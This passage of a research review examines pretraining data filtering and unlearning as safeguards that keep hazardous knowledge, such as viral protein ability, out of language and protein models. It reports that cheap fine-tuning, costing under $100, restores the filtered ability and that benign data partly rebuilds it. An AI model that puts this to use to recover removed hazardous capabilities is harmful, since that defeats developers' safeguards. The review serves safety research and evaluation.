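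Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model needs hazardous knowledge to refuse hazardous requests. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. It probably learned to recognise unfamiliar material. But models trained on filtered data were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so they might struggle to refuse only the dangerous part of a subject.

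The most recent test, from the UK AI Security Institute and its collaborators, used models that read protein sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. At 650 million parameters, leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161. The loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size.

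Filtering was selective, but its effects didn't last. Fine-tuning on the missing viral families almost entirely restored the lost abilities, and the computation cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter would also cost less than $100, assuming the attacker already had suitable texts. Resistance to 10,000 training steps is impressive compared with other safeguards, but it is cheap to overcome. Scale, an AI company, also reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of filtered biology models and be recoverable by common techniques.

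Fine-tuning the 650-million-parameter model on viral proteins also made it slightly worse at other proteins, raising its loss on them by 0.011 to 0.026. This was probably caused by training on viral proteins alone rather than by limited capacity, since the unfiltered model of the same size had learned both kinds of protein without this decline. Whenever a model loses one ability while learning another, the cause may likewise be the training rather than limited capacity.

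### How much benign ability needs the hazardous data

These filtered models show that a network can have nearly all the measured benign abilities without training on the hazardous data. Most of the damage from unlearning therefore comes from the difficulty of removing the knowledge from a network that already has it, rather than from lacking the knowledge.

Ordinary networks may still store the two together. Suppose a protein model uses one feature to recognise how both viral and non-viral proteins fold. Deleting that feature from a model trained on both would harm its performance on both, even though a model trained only on non-viral proteins can learn the same feature.

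Hazardous abilities seem to depend more on benign data than benign abilities do on hazardous data. Maiwald and colleagues' models trained without viral data still got better at predicting the effects of viral mutations as they grew, and their improvement was 36 per cent of that in the unfiltered models. Fine-tuning a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63 per cent of its original gap on viral proteins. Benign data evidently teaches part of the hazardous ability, which supports Barez and colleagues' warning that a model may rebuild what a developer removes.

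The selectivity is also between subjects, not between uses, since tests on non-viral proteins don't measure how much less useful the model becomes to a vaccine researcher. Roland and colleagues accept that no method may be able to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a desirable one when the two overlap heavily. Cloud and colleagues accept the same limit for their own method and hope only that it will make the tradeoff more efficient.

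Filtering is also a rough test of the capacity view. If viral proteins were using scarce capacity, leaving them out of training should improve performance on other proteins, especially in the smallest models. Filtering hardly changed the loss on non-viral proteins at any model size. It did improve predictions of which parts of a non-viral protein touch each other, but only in the smallest model and the two largest, not in the two between. The filtered models had also trained on more non-viral sequences, because all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Neither result suggests a serious shortage of capacity, but the filter removed less than 5 per cent of the sequences, so it may have freed little capacity.

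### More parameters or more room

In all four studies that compared sizes, separation improved as models grew.

| Study | Parameters | Amount of training data | What happened in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 8 to 64 million | Grew with the model | Less unlabelled Spanish leaked |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Grew with the model | Filtering removed more medical ability |
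| Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Grew with the model | Filtering and deleting modules both removed more |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Fixed | Filtering removed more ability with viral proteins |

Most of these trends don't measure overlap, so they support the capacity view less than they seem to. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models improve on any subject mainly by learning general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other texts, while larger models also learn details specific to the subject and so lose more when texts about it are removed. Maiwald and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because the gap widened as the unfiltered models improved faster with size. If so, filtering would have a larger effect on larger models even if their features overlapped just as much as those of small models.

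Leakage is closer to a measure of entanglement. Between Shilov and colleagues' smallest and largest models, the number of reserved neurons doubled while the training text grew about eightfold. If Spanish had leaked because the reserved neurons were full, leakage should have risen, but it fell. The extra room from a residual stream four times as wide could have helped, as could the longer training, which gave the model more time to store the labelled Spanish in the reserved part.

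None of the studies cited here isolates capacity by varying only a model's width and measuring the damage from the same edit. Maiwald and colleagues come closest because they fixed the amount of data, but they measured the effect of filtering rather than the damage from editing. They trained one model per setting, and the effect of filtering was still growing in the larger models when training stopped. The smaller overlaps in wider Gemma models and the conflicting results on the alignment tax come from models that differ in even more ways.

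Even the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much room a model has for features. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia models range from 34 to 254 million parameters, a 7.5-fold increase, but the residual stream widens only 2.7-fold, from 384 to 1,024 dimensions. A wider model is also just as crowded if it learns proportionally more features. In the second section's example of 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, ablating one feature removes a total of about 23 features' worth of signal from the others. Doubling only the width reduces this to about 11. Doubling the number of features too keeps the total at about 23 but spreads it over twice as many features, so each loses half as much. A test of any one ability would then show less damage in the larger model, even though its features have no more room.
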